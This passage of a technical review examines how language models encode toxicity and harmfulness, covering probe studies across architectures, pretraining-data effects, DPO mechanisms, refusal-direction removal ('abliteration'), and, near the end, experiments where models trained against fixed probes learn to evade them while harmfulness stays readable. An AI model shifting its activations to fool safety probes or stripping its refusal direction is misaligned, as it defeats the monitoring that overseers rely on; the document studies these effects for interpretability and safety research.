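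A wider residual stream has room for more directions that barely overlap, which might make toxicity easier to separate from other concepts. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest this as a reason harmful and harmless prompts were more mixed in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, than in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3,072. Their results for Qwen2-0.5B are evidence against width being the main factor, because that model has only 896 dimensions but scored better than Llama-3.2-1B with all three methods.

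State-space models differ more fundamentally because they replace attention with a running summary of the text. In simplified form, the summary h after token t is

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

where x_t is the new input and A_t determines how much of the old summary survives. If every step kept 95% of the signal from an insult, about 8% would remain after 50 tokens. A model such as Mamba can learn to keep important information for longer, because A_t depends on the input. Still, a toxicity probe on the last token might lose accuracy with distance more quickly in Mamba than in a transformer, whose attention can look directly at the insult.

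Linear methods do not seem to require attention. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduces steering vectors and the tuned lens in Mamba and RWKV, which both carry information forward in a running state. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a usable refusal direction in transformers, Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers.

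### Mamba and transformers on the same tasks

*Refit the Probe* compares small transformers and Mamba models trained from scratch on the same data, keeping everything except the architecture as similar as possible. Each model has four layers, 128 dimensions and about 830,000 parameters. The parity task requires tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and the Dyck task requires tracking how many brackets are open.

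The study trained linear and MLP probes to predict these quantities and averaged the results over four training runs. The last row of the table is approximate because it combines two sets of reported results.

| Task and model | Layer | Linear probe | MLP probe | MLP's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba | 4 | 99.79% | 99.96% | 0.17 |
| Parity, transformer | 4 | 99.93% | 99.95% | 0.02 |
| Dyck, Mamba | 2 | 99.94% | 100.00% | 0.06 |
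| Dyck, transformer | 1 | 99.21% | 99.96% | 0.75 |
| Dyck, Mamba | 1 | about 83% | about 89% | 6.05 |

Every row except the last is for the layer where the quantity becomes readable. On Dyck, the MLP probe beats the linear probe by about 6 points at Mamba's first layer, but the gap almost disappears one layer later. *Refit the Probe* interprets this as a partly non-linear encoding that deeper layers make linear.

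The transformer's linear probe is already right 99.21% of the time at the first layer, so no other probe could gain more than 0.79 points. The MLP probe's larger gain in Mamba therefore doesn't show that Mamba's encoding is eight times as non-linear as the transformer's. As a share of the linear probe's errors, the MLP probe removes more in the transformer (about 95%) than in Mamba (roughly a third). The clearer difference is that the transformer makes bracket depth linearly readable one layer sooner.

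This head start also depends on the task. On parity, both architectures need all four layers before a linear probe has nearly perfect accuracy. Neither architecture seems to store the answer along a single direction. After the study removed the probe's direction and trained a new linear probe, accuracy was still 100% for the transformer on Dyck and 98.8% for Mamba on parity.

What a model learns to predict can matter more than its architecture. In another experiment, models trained on the same kind of bracket sequences, but some learned to predict how many brackets were open and others learned to predict the type of the most recently opened bracket that was still open. The study then tested whether a linear probe at the third layer could identify the bracket type, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

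| Model learned to predict | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket type | 96% | 80% |
| Number of open brackets | 54% | 50% |

Changing the training target lowered accuracy by 42 points in the transformer and 30 in Mamba, while changing the architecture shifted it by at most 16 points. The models are tiny and the tasks have exact rules, so these numbers don't apply to toxicity. But the results show that training can strongly affect what a linear probe detects, even when the architecture and input text stay the same.

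### A matched pair for toxicity

Existing larger models would allow a similar comparison for toxicity. The models released with *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the architecture, used the same tokeniser as the Pythia family of transformers and the same dataset, the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. Both families were trained on 300 billion tokens. A slur splits into the same tokens in both, and both have learned from the same examples of abuse. Both are also base models, so safety fine-tuning cannot explain a difference between them. A literature search found no toxicity probes trained on this pair.

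*Refit the Probe* fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M to count brackets in Python code. A linear probe came within one point of its best accuracy 55% of the way through Pythia's layers, compared with 83% in Mamba. If toxicity followed the same pattern, probing both models halfway through would find a more readable signal in Pythia, even if their best layers were equally good. A fair comparison would therefore test linear and non-linear probes at every layer.

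The probes must also use equivalent activations. Standard software returns a Mamba block's output separately from the residual stream that enters the block, so a researcher who saves only the residual stream misses that block's output. *Refit the Probe* found that this mistake changes the activations by about 31% of their length in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end. This alone could create an apparent difference between architectures.

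The models would still differ in quality, because Mamba predicts text better than a Pythia model of similar size. Mamba-370M has a perplexity of 8.28 on the Pile, compared with 9.95 for Pythia-410M and 7.82 for Pythia-1B. Including both Pythia models would help show whether a difference in the toxicity probes comes from the architecture or from how well each model predicts text. If the linearity gap were similar in all three, architecture would be an unlikely explanation for differences between Llama and Qwen, whose blocks are far more alike than those of Mamba and Pythia.

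## What the pretraining data contributes

Mamba and Pythia models trained on the same data differ in architecture. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the data instead, training the same 1-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of toxic text. This avoids the problem that model families differ in many ways at once. They conclude that a model forms a clearer linear representation of toxicity when it is trained on more toxic text. If so, developers who filter out such text may make their models harder to detoxify later.

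### Why rare concepts might share directions

The explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than dimensions has to store some of them along overlapping directions. Li and colleagues measure a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction v_i and the direction of any other feature:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

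Steering is less precise when the toxicity direction is highly entangled with directions for other concepts. If it had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a direction for politics, moving an activation 2 units along the toxicity direction would also move it 1.8 units along the politics direction. With a cosine similarity of 0.2, the side effect would be only 0.4 units.

To test whether frequency affects entanglement, they trained tiny transformers with a four-dimensional residual stream. The training data came from three artificial sources, each of which produced four distinct sequences, for 12 features in total. No arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions can bring every feature's entanglement below

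√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

They then made one source rarer than the others, by varying amounts, and trained ten models on each mixture. As the rare source's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features fell sharply towards that of the other features, which was about 0.8. That is still far above the minimum, so more data made the rare features about as separate as the common ones but did not give them directions of their own.

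A simple calculation suggests why this might happen. Suppose a model must represent politics, sport and toxicity in two dimensions, and that confusing two concepts adds a loss equal to the product of their frequencies times the squared cosine between their directions. The model could space the three directions evenly, so that every pair has an absolute cosine of 0.5, or it could give sport and toxicity the same direction and put politics at right angles to both.

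| Share of the text | Cost of even spacing | Cost of a shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Politics 49%, sport 49%, toxicity 2% | 0.065 | 0.010 |

The model does better by spacing concepts evenly when they are equally common in the training data, but if toxic text is rare, merging toxicity with sport works better because few examples require distinguishing the two. Real models have thousands of dimensions and an unknown number of concepts, so the benefit of merging could be much smaller.

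*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from full-sized models, though for facts rather than toxicity. For relations such as the one between a country and its capital, a linear map captured the relation better when the two terms appeared together more often in the pretraining data. This correlation can't establish that frequency causes linearity.

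### Adding 4chan posts to the training data

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with the architecture of OLMo-1B, an openly documented model. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 constant, raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained two models on each mixture.

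They then trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head, using the last token of each of 8,960 human-labeled ToxiGen statements. Each model has 24 layers with 16 heads working in parallel in each layer, so there were 384 probes per model. Average probe accuracy on held-out statements was higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the one trained only on C4 (p = 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points.

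The average gain of about one point is small, but the distribution of accuracies also had a longer right tail in the 4chan model, meaning that more heads were unusually good at detecting toxicity. Li and colleagues consider this tail more important than the average because their steering method changes only the 30 best heads.

The test seems to treat the heads of two trained models as the sample, so the p-value is evidence only that those two models differ. Testing 384 heads can't show whether another pair of training runs would differ in the same way.

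Li and colleagues also trained probes on Jigsaw comments at every layer of the residual stream. For the most accurate layer, they listed the 50 tokens closest to the probe's direction and counted about 6 toxic ones in the C4 model and 11 in the 4chan model. With lists this short, the difference could easily be chance. The 4chan list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", which name a group and are not insults, so that probe may partly reflect whom the forum's users attack.

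4chan differs from C4 in much more than toxicity. Posts on a political board often discuss ethnic and religious minorities, and ToxiGen's statements are about minority groups. A model that has read more about these groups might represent the statements better for that reason alone. The 4chan model also trained on more text, 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts on MMLU, where the scores hardly differed, but they don't report the same comparison for the probes. A useful control would add the same amount of civil forum discussion about the same groups in place of the 4chan posts.

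### What happened after steering

The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the outputs of the chosen heads along their probes' directions while the model generates. The table compares the C4 model with the one trained on 10% 4chan, which gave the best results. Toxicity is Perspective's score from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Intervention | ToxiGen, 0% / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% / 10% | Loss, 0% / 10% |
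|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Without intervention, the 4chan model is more toxic than the C4 model. At every steering strength it is less toxic, but its loss also rises more, so comparing the models at equal strength overstates the benefit of the 4chan data. Comparing them at similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model both give a loss of almost 2.9. At those settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). On RealToxicityPrompts, it has an advantage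 at similar loss only with weak steering.

The loss figures also fit poorly with the proposed mechanism. If 4chan text had made toxicity less entangled with other concepts, steering should damage the model's general ability less. Instead, strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and 0.28 in the C4 model. The mechanism could still be right, because the same strength setting may move activations further in one model than in the other. But Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy transformers, so there is no direct evidence that it fell in OLMo.

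With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below the C4 model's level. The toy experiment does not predict this increase. It may occur because the unsteered model becomes more toxic as the share rises, leaving more toxicity for steering to remove.

The 4chan model also responded better to a simple prompt and to DPO. After DPO, its toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 13.0, compared with 29.7 for the C4 model, at nearly the same loss. Neither method relies on a linear direction, so the 4chan model may simply have learned more about what counts as toxic, whether or not it represents this linearly.

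The experiment used only linear probes, so it leaves open whether adding toxic data makes the representation of toxicity more linear. Suppose adding 4chan data improves a linear probe from 75% to 76% and an MLP from 80% to 83%. Toxicity would be easier to read linearly, but the linearity gap would have grown from 5 points to 7. Li and colleagues also tested only one model size. The best share of toxic text could be quite different for a larger model, which has more dimensions and perhaps more concepts to fit into them.

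### When the encoding appears during training

Waldis and colleagues also examined how toxicity encoding changes as a model trains on more data, by applying their layer-by-layer probes to six intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-7B. By 100,000 training steps, less than a third of the way through, the encoding was nearly as strong as at the end of training. After that, the main change was less variation between probes. The model's behaviour followed a similar course. Its expected maximum toxicity on toxic openings, averaged over the six toxicity attributes, was 0.50 after 5,000 steps, 0.57 after 100,000 and 0.58 at the end.

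Only one of these checkpoints comes before 100,000 steps, so the encoding may have appeared much earlier. Some of it may not need any training, because a linear probe can distinguish texts by their words even when the token vectors are random.

Maruyama and Pace found this for harmful requests, in a LessWrong forum post. Their work has not been peer reviewed, and the post carries an automated rejection notice under the site's rule against text written with language models. They released their code and the directions they computed, so others can check the results. They took 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from initialisation to the final chat model, and computed a difference-of-means direction for each of seven kinds of harmful request, including hate speech, violence and privacy violations.

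The directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 even near initialisation. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning, the AUROC started between 0.6 and 0.8 and rose unevenly over training. Most of the early success therefore came from shared vocabulary.

The seven directions never merged into one. Violence stayed close to a general harmfulness direction throughout training, while hate speech and especially privacy stayed further away. But it is hard to judge how much the directions share, because Maruyama and Pace subtracted the same harmless average from every category's average. Even if two categories' averages and the harmless average were mutually perpendicular and equally long, the resulting directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

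Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, separated the effect of single words from that of context more carefully, for moral concepts, by training linear probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps. On sentence pairs that differed in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", the probes were about 95% accurate by step 4,000 and then stopped improving. Accuracy rose more slowly and levelled off at about 77% on pairs where the moral difference depended on context, as when someone lies to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother.

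The context-dependent pairs came in four types. A probe was trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with them. Its accuracy rose from close to chance at initialisation to about 82% by step 9,000, compared with about 60% for a classifier given only the words. Early training can therefore produce a linear encoding that captures more than vocabulary, at least for moral judgments.

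Because accuracy stops changing so early, Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise a probe can tolerate. He added noise with standard deviation σ to the activations and recorded the smallest σ at which accuracy fell below 60%. When he rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size, this critical noise rose only slightly, from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000, so the encoding remained about as robust. Without rescaling, critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 over the same period, but that result depends on the size of the activations. If every activation shrank by half, the same noise would do more damage even though the classes were no closer together relative to their spread.

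Training data did affect robustness in a smaller experiment. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the checkpoint from step 1,000 on fables, on writing by Darwin, or on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy ended at 74% to 75% in all three cases, but critical noise, adjusted for activation size, was 1.37 after the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 after the two natural texts. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that varied text may produce a more robust encoding than repetition, and that accuracy alone can miss such effects.

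### Filtering and the amount of toxic text

Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment at another model size. The closest study from 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, concerns unsafe content in general. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, most of the models also received harmful pages rewritten with explanations of the danger, as well as examples of refusals. One group never received either.

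The models trained only on safe text were the most likely to complete harmful prompts before any instruction tuning, which is consistent with the view that a model needs some exposure to harmful material. Linear probes on the last layer separated safe from unsafe web pages better when the rewritten material was introduced earlier. But the models that started earlier were also trained on more of this material, so the benefit may come from the amount rather than the timing.

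The separation was clearest when Sam and colleagues also inserted a special warning token, a label that ordinary toxic text lacks, at random points in harmful text. This setup nearly guarantees the result. Next-token log-odds are linear in the last layer's activations, so a model that learns to predict the warning token has to make harmfulness linearly readable there.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering need not make a model harder to control. Models trained on data with medical content removed token by token learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. But a model can recognise a medical question from a few technical terms even if it has learned little about medicine, and recognising contempt in ordinary words probably takes more exposure.

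Two papers give reasons to doubt that filtering is sufficient. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than removing documents about badly behaved ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found, in an artificial medical setting, that models could combine entirely safe training examples to produce unsafe behaviour. Neither result concerns how models encode toxicity. Filtering remains common practice. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content from the pretraining data.

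Even after filtering, a large model's training data may contain plenty of toxic text. Waldis and colleagues found that OLMo-7B encoded toxicity strongly and consistently, although its developers had curated its data to reduce toxicity. If only 0.1% of its 2.5 trillion training tokens were toxic, it would have been trained on 2.5 billion toxic tokens, slightly more than the model with 10% 4chan data was. Waldis and colleagues also found that Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, encoded toxicity more weakly than Llama 3, trained on more than 15 trillion, and suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. The total amount of toxic text may therefore matter as well as its share, but the 4chan experiment can't separate their effects because the amount and the share rose together.

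## What safety fine-tuning changes

The 4chan experiment varied a model's pretraining data. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions, decline harmful requests and write less abuse. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning holds its architecture and pretraining data fixed, so it can isolate the effect of fine-tuning on how the model encodes toxicity.

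### Separability before and after tuning

Linear probes detect harmful requests well even in base models, which suggests that safety tuning does not create this linear encoding. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), probes on three base models separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-tuned models built from them. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a prompt but ignores their order, scored 0.834 to 0.846.

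At the midpoint of each range, the bag-of-words classifier ranks about 16% of harmful–benign pairs incorrectly, the base models about 7% and the tuned models about 4%. Most of the separability therefore exists before tuning, and much of it can be achieved from the words alone. But tuning removes nearly half of the base models' errors, which is easy to miss when all the scores are close to 1. The improvement may not come from safety examples, because the tuned models were also trained to follow instructions in general.

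*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compares the base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" versions of small models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. An abliterated model is a tuned model with the refusal direction edited out of its weights. Directions fitted to 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts had an average AUROC of 0.982, and the three versions within a family differed by at most 0.013. The abliterated models were within 0.003 of the tuned ones, so removing the refusal direction hardly affects how well a probe detects harmfulness.

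Scores this close to the maximum would make an effect of tuning hard to see. The task may also have been easy. All the harmful prompts from one source ended in a full stop, while most of the ordinary prompts did not. The study removed this punctuation, which alone would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

Tuning changed the direction. The table shows how well the base model's difference-of-means direction detected harmful prompts in the tuned model.

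| Family | Angle between base and tuned directions | AUROC of base direction in tuned model | Difference from tuned model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | −0.002 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | +0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | −0.010 |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 0.922 | −0.057 |

In Gemma, the change would matter for detecting harmful prompts. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts, the direction from before fine-tuning detects 17.5% of harmful ones, while the tuned model's own direction detects 75.1%.

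The angles are harder to interpret. Removing refusal from the tuned Llama model rotated its harmfulness direction by 42°, slightly more than all of its instruction tuning had rotated it, but hardly changed the AUROC. Sampling error can also produce large angles. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, ten toxicity probes trained on different sets of 500 replies, at the same layer of the same model, had an average cosine of 0.25 between them, an angle of about 75°. Those probes were logistic regressions, whose weights usually vary more between samples than a difference of means does, so sampling error probably doesn't explain all of Gemma's 73°. Sampling error is a bigger problem for the rotation across layers that Atil and colleagues reported, because they also compared logistic regression weights.

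The harmful-intent study also removed the difference-of-means direction from the tuned models' activations and fitted a new direction to what was left. The average AUROC fell to 0.598. Removing that direction gives the two classes the same average, which leaves a new linear classifier almost nothing to use. As in the earlier example with insults and threats, the drop therefore doesn't show that one direction carried nearly all the signal. Shah and colleagues' new probes probably did better because removing a probe's weight vector leaves the averages different.

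### Toxic language after instruction tuning

Waldis and colleagues used their layer-by-layer probes to compare how six base models and their instruction-tuned versions represent toxic language. Instruction tuning lowered the expected maximum toxicity of replies to toxic openings from 0.62 to 0.33. It also made the opening's toxicity easier to predict from the activations and the reply's toxicity harder to predict, mainly in the upper layers. These changes were larger for threats and insults, which depend more on context than profanity does.

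The lower scores for reply toxicity may be partly a statistical effect. Tuned models write little abuse, so random error in Perspective's ratings limits the correlation more, as it does for threats.

Where the probe uses the reply's activations, the higher scores for the opening's toxicity could also come from the reply's wording. Tuned models often write stock phrases such as "as a helpful assistant". If they do this more after toxic openings, the probe could predict the opening's toxicity by detecting these phrases.

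Across the twelve models, those that encoded the opening's toxicity more strongly in the reply's activations wrote less toxic replies to toxic openings, with a correlation of −0.89. But six models are safety-tuned and six are not, so anything else that tuning changes would correlate similarly with the toxicity of the replies.

### How DPO reduces toxicity in GPT-2

DPO can target toxic language more directly, because the rejected answers in its training pairs can be toxic continuations. In Lee and colleagues' earlier study of GPT-2-medium, DPO left the toxic value vectors in place but made their neurons less active. The rest of the weights also hardly changed, with cosine similarities to the original weights above 0.99.

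A neuron's activation is f(k · x), so fine-tuning can reduce it by changing either the key vector k or the incoming activation x. DPO barely changed the key vectors, but at layer 19 it shifted the incoming activations in a consistent direction, away from the region where neuron 770, one of the most toxic, is active.

Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in the value vectors of many earlier neurons. Most of these neurons are inactive for a given text, but GPT-2's version of f gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. Suppose DPO moves the value vector of a neuron with activation −0.1 by −0.01 along some direction. This change adds 0.001 along that direction, and the same change in 5,000 such neurons adds 5. If each unit added lowers k · x for a toxic neuron by 0.5, then k · x falls from 2 to −0.5, and the toxic neuron's activation drops from 1.95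 to −0.15.

Multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10 after DPO raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, about the same as before DPO (0.453), with no loss of fluency. This can only work if DPO left the neurons weakly active on some tokens. When k · x is 0.2, multiplying the key vector by 10 raises the activation from 0.12 to 1.95, but when k · x is clearly negative, the activation stays near zero. The experiment shows that these neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that turning them down was the main way DPO reduced toxicity.

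### An effect spread over many neurons

Yang and colleagues tested whether DPO works mainly through the toxic neurons. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If so, the change should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did.

| Model | Original toxicity | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed | After DPO |
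|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. To explain the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how each MLP neuron's contribution along the toxicity probe changed after DPO. The contribution fell for between 52% and 58% of neurons and rose for the others. They sorted the neurons with reduced contributions into four groups, based on whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO.

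| Model | Towards toxicity, positive | Towards toxicity, negative | Away from toxicity, positive | Away from toxicity, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 6.9% | 39.1% | 3.2% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4% | 24.4% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 28.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7% | 20.3% | 20.2% | 29.8% |

These are shares of the number of neurons, not of the reduction in toxicity. Setting the neurons in all four groups to their activations after DPO reproduces most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeds it in GPT-2 and Mistral. The effect can be larger than DPO's because this intervention leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted toward toxicity.

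The four groups are weaker evidence of a mechanism than this suggests, because sorting neurons by two yes-or-no properties always gives four groups. If DPO had changed activations at random, each group in Llama would have contained about a quarter of the neurons. Even then, about half of all neurons would have pushed less towards toxicity, and changing only that half would probably have reduced toxicity too. It is more informative that the toxic neurons explain so little of DPO's effect, especially in Llama and Gemma.

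The groups also depend on treating toxicity as one direction. When Yang and colleagues extracted three main directions from GPT-2's toxic value vectors, most neurons pointed towards toxicity along one of them and away from it along another, so they no longer fell into clear groups.

### Whether the accounts of DPO conflict

Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 study and Yang and colleagues' four-model extension both found that DPO makes tiny changes to many weights and leaves the toxic value vectors in place. They differ on how much of the effect goes through the toxic neurons, and the patching results support Yang and colleagues. The shift that Lee and colleagues found could still account for much of the effect that doesn't go through those neurons, because it stays in the residual stream and could lower the scores of swear words at the output directly.

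Waldis and colleagues instead measured how well new linear probes can predict toxicity scores after DPO. They used detoxified versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya-23, a multilingual model. Expected maximum toxicity after toxic openings fell from 0.63 to 0.33 for Llama 2, from 0.63 to 0.29 for Llama 3 and from 0.37 to 0.18 for Aya-23. The probes became substantially less accurate at all layers, especially the upper ones, and they conclude that DPO prunes information about toxicity.

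This result is compatible with the toxic value vectors surviving, because a model can keep the vectors that make swear words more likely and still lose information about how toxic its prompt was. It also shows that DPO did more in these models than add the same vector to every text's activations, since that wouldn't affect the accuracy of a newly trained probe.

Probes also became worse at predicting the number of words in the prompt from the activations, so the loss wasn't specific to toxicity. DPO may have removed many kinds of information. Or it may have changed the scale of the activations, which could make probes harder to train because Waldis and colleagues used the same training settings throughout. Some of the missing information could also have become non-linearly encoded, which linear probes alone can't show.

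### Training against toxicity probes

Ordinary DPO does not reward a model for making toxicity undetectable to a probe. If training instead penalises activations that a linear probe labels toxic, the model could reduce the penalty by encoding toxicity in a form that linear probes can't detect. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* tests two ways of training with probes on a version of Gemma-3-1B that had not had safety training.

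The first is DPO. The model writes five replies to each toxic comment, and training prefers the one that a probe scores lowest over the one it scores highest. As a comparison, a separate text classifier chooses the replies instead. The second method fine-tunes the model on toxic comments and adds the probe's toxicity probability p(h) to the usual loss for predicting text:

L = L_text + λ p(h)

Here h is the average activation at layer 20. The probe stays fixed, and training changes the model's activations to lower the probe's score. For replies to 100 toxic comments, the table gives the share of replies that the classifier flagged. It also gives the AUROC of linear probes that were not used in the training. "Earlier probes" were trained before fine-tuning, and "new probes" after it.

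| Fine-tuning | Toxic replies | Earlier probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, classifier chooses | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

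Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. DPO reduced this share whichever judge chose the replies. The penalty only slightly limited the increase caused by training on toxic comments. Each setting had one run, and the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies.

New linear probes still detected toxicity well in every case except DPO with the classifier, where their AUROC was 0.770. The earlier probes scored 0.866 on that same model, so toxicity was still linearly readable there. The new probes may have missed the better linear boundary because they had too few toxic examples. If each trained on 500 replies, as the earlier probes did, and 11% were toxic, it had only about 55 toxic replies.

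The study suggests that DPO with probes preserves the signal because the model has to maintain the features that distinguish preferred from rejected replies. But DPO trains only on the text of the chosen pairs, so the model receives no information about the probe's internal features either way. Any real difference between the two versions would have to come from which replies the probe and the classifier chose.

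### Training against linear and non-linear probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) puts more direct pressure on the encoding, though for harmfulness and honesty instead of toxicity. The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct and an abliterated Llama 3 8B, which both usually comply with harmful requests. At each step, the model writes replies, and each probe k gives every token's activation h a score:

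z_k(h) = w_k · φ(h) + b_k

A linear probe uses φ(h) = h. A non-linear probe uses φ(h) = relu(Eh + e), with a learned matrix E and vector e. The main comparison is between one linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear probes, which flags a token if any score is above zero. For each probe k, the training loss includes max(0, 1 + z_k(h)), where z_k(h) is the probe's score, so these terms are all zero once every score is below −1. A second term discourages changes to the model's answers to ordinary requests.

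When the probes stayed fixed, the models learned to evade them. The probe loss fell to zero, but the replies still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which measures how much a reply helps with a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had both moved in the same direction until the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary, but the two classes remained as separable as before.

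Harmful compliance fell substantially when the researchers kept updating the probes during training. The updated linear probe rotated up to about 90° from its starting direction. The table shows how well a new linear probe could detect harmfulness after this training, at each model's best layer.

| Model trained against | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
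| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |

With 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples, an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.016, so most of these differences could be chance. The pattern also doesn't fit evasion. If training made harmfulness non-linear and so harder for linear probes to detect, the score should be lowest after training against a linear probe, but that score hardly changed. Instead, the largest drop in the paper, from 0.97 to 0.91 on another dataset, came after training Mistral against the non-linear probes.

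For honesty, new linear probes in Qwen3-14B scored 0.98 to 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with the set of non-linear probes, and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. Using several probes evidently helped more than making them non-linear.

The replies make the drop in harmful compliance less impressive. At most 1% were explicit refusals, and many, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Removing the refusal direction from the trained models barely increased their harmfulness, because they rarely refuse anyway, but it raised the standard Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76.

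The recovered signal may also be something simpler than harmfulness. In another harmless recipe from the trained Llama model, a new linear probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a probe that mostly recognises alarming words would also score "bomb" highly. Fine-tuning can hardly stop a probe from detecting such words if the probe may use any layer, because early layers still contain the words' embeddings. A stricter test would use texts whose harmfulness or toxicity depends on context, and train new linear and non-linear probes at the layer that the training targeted.
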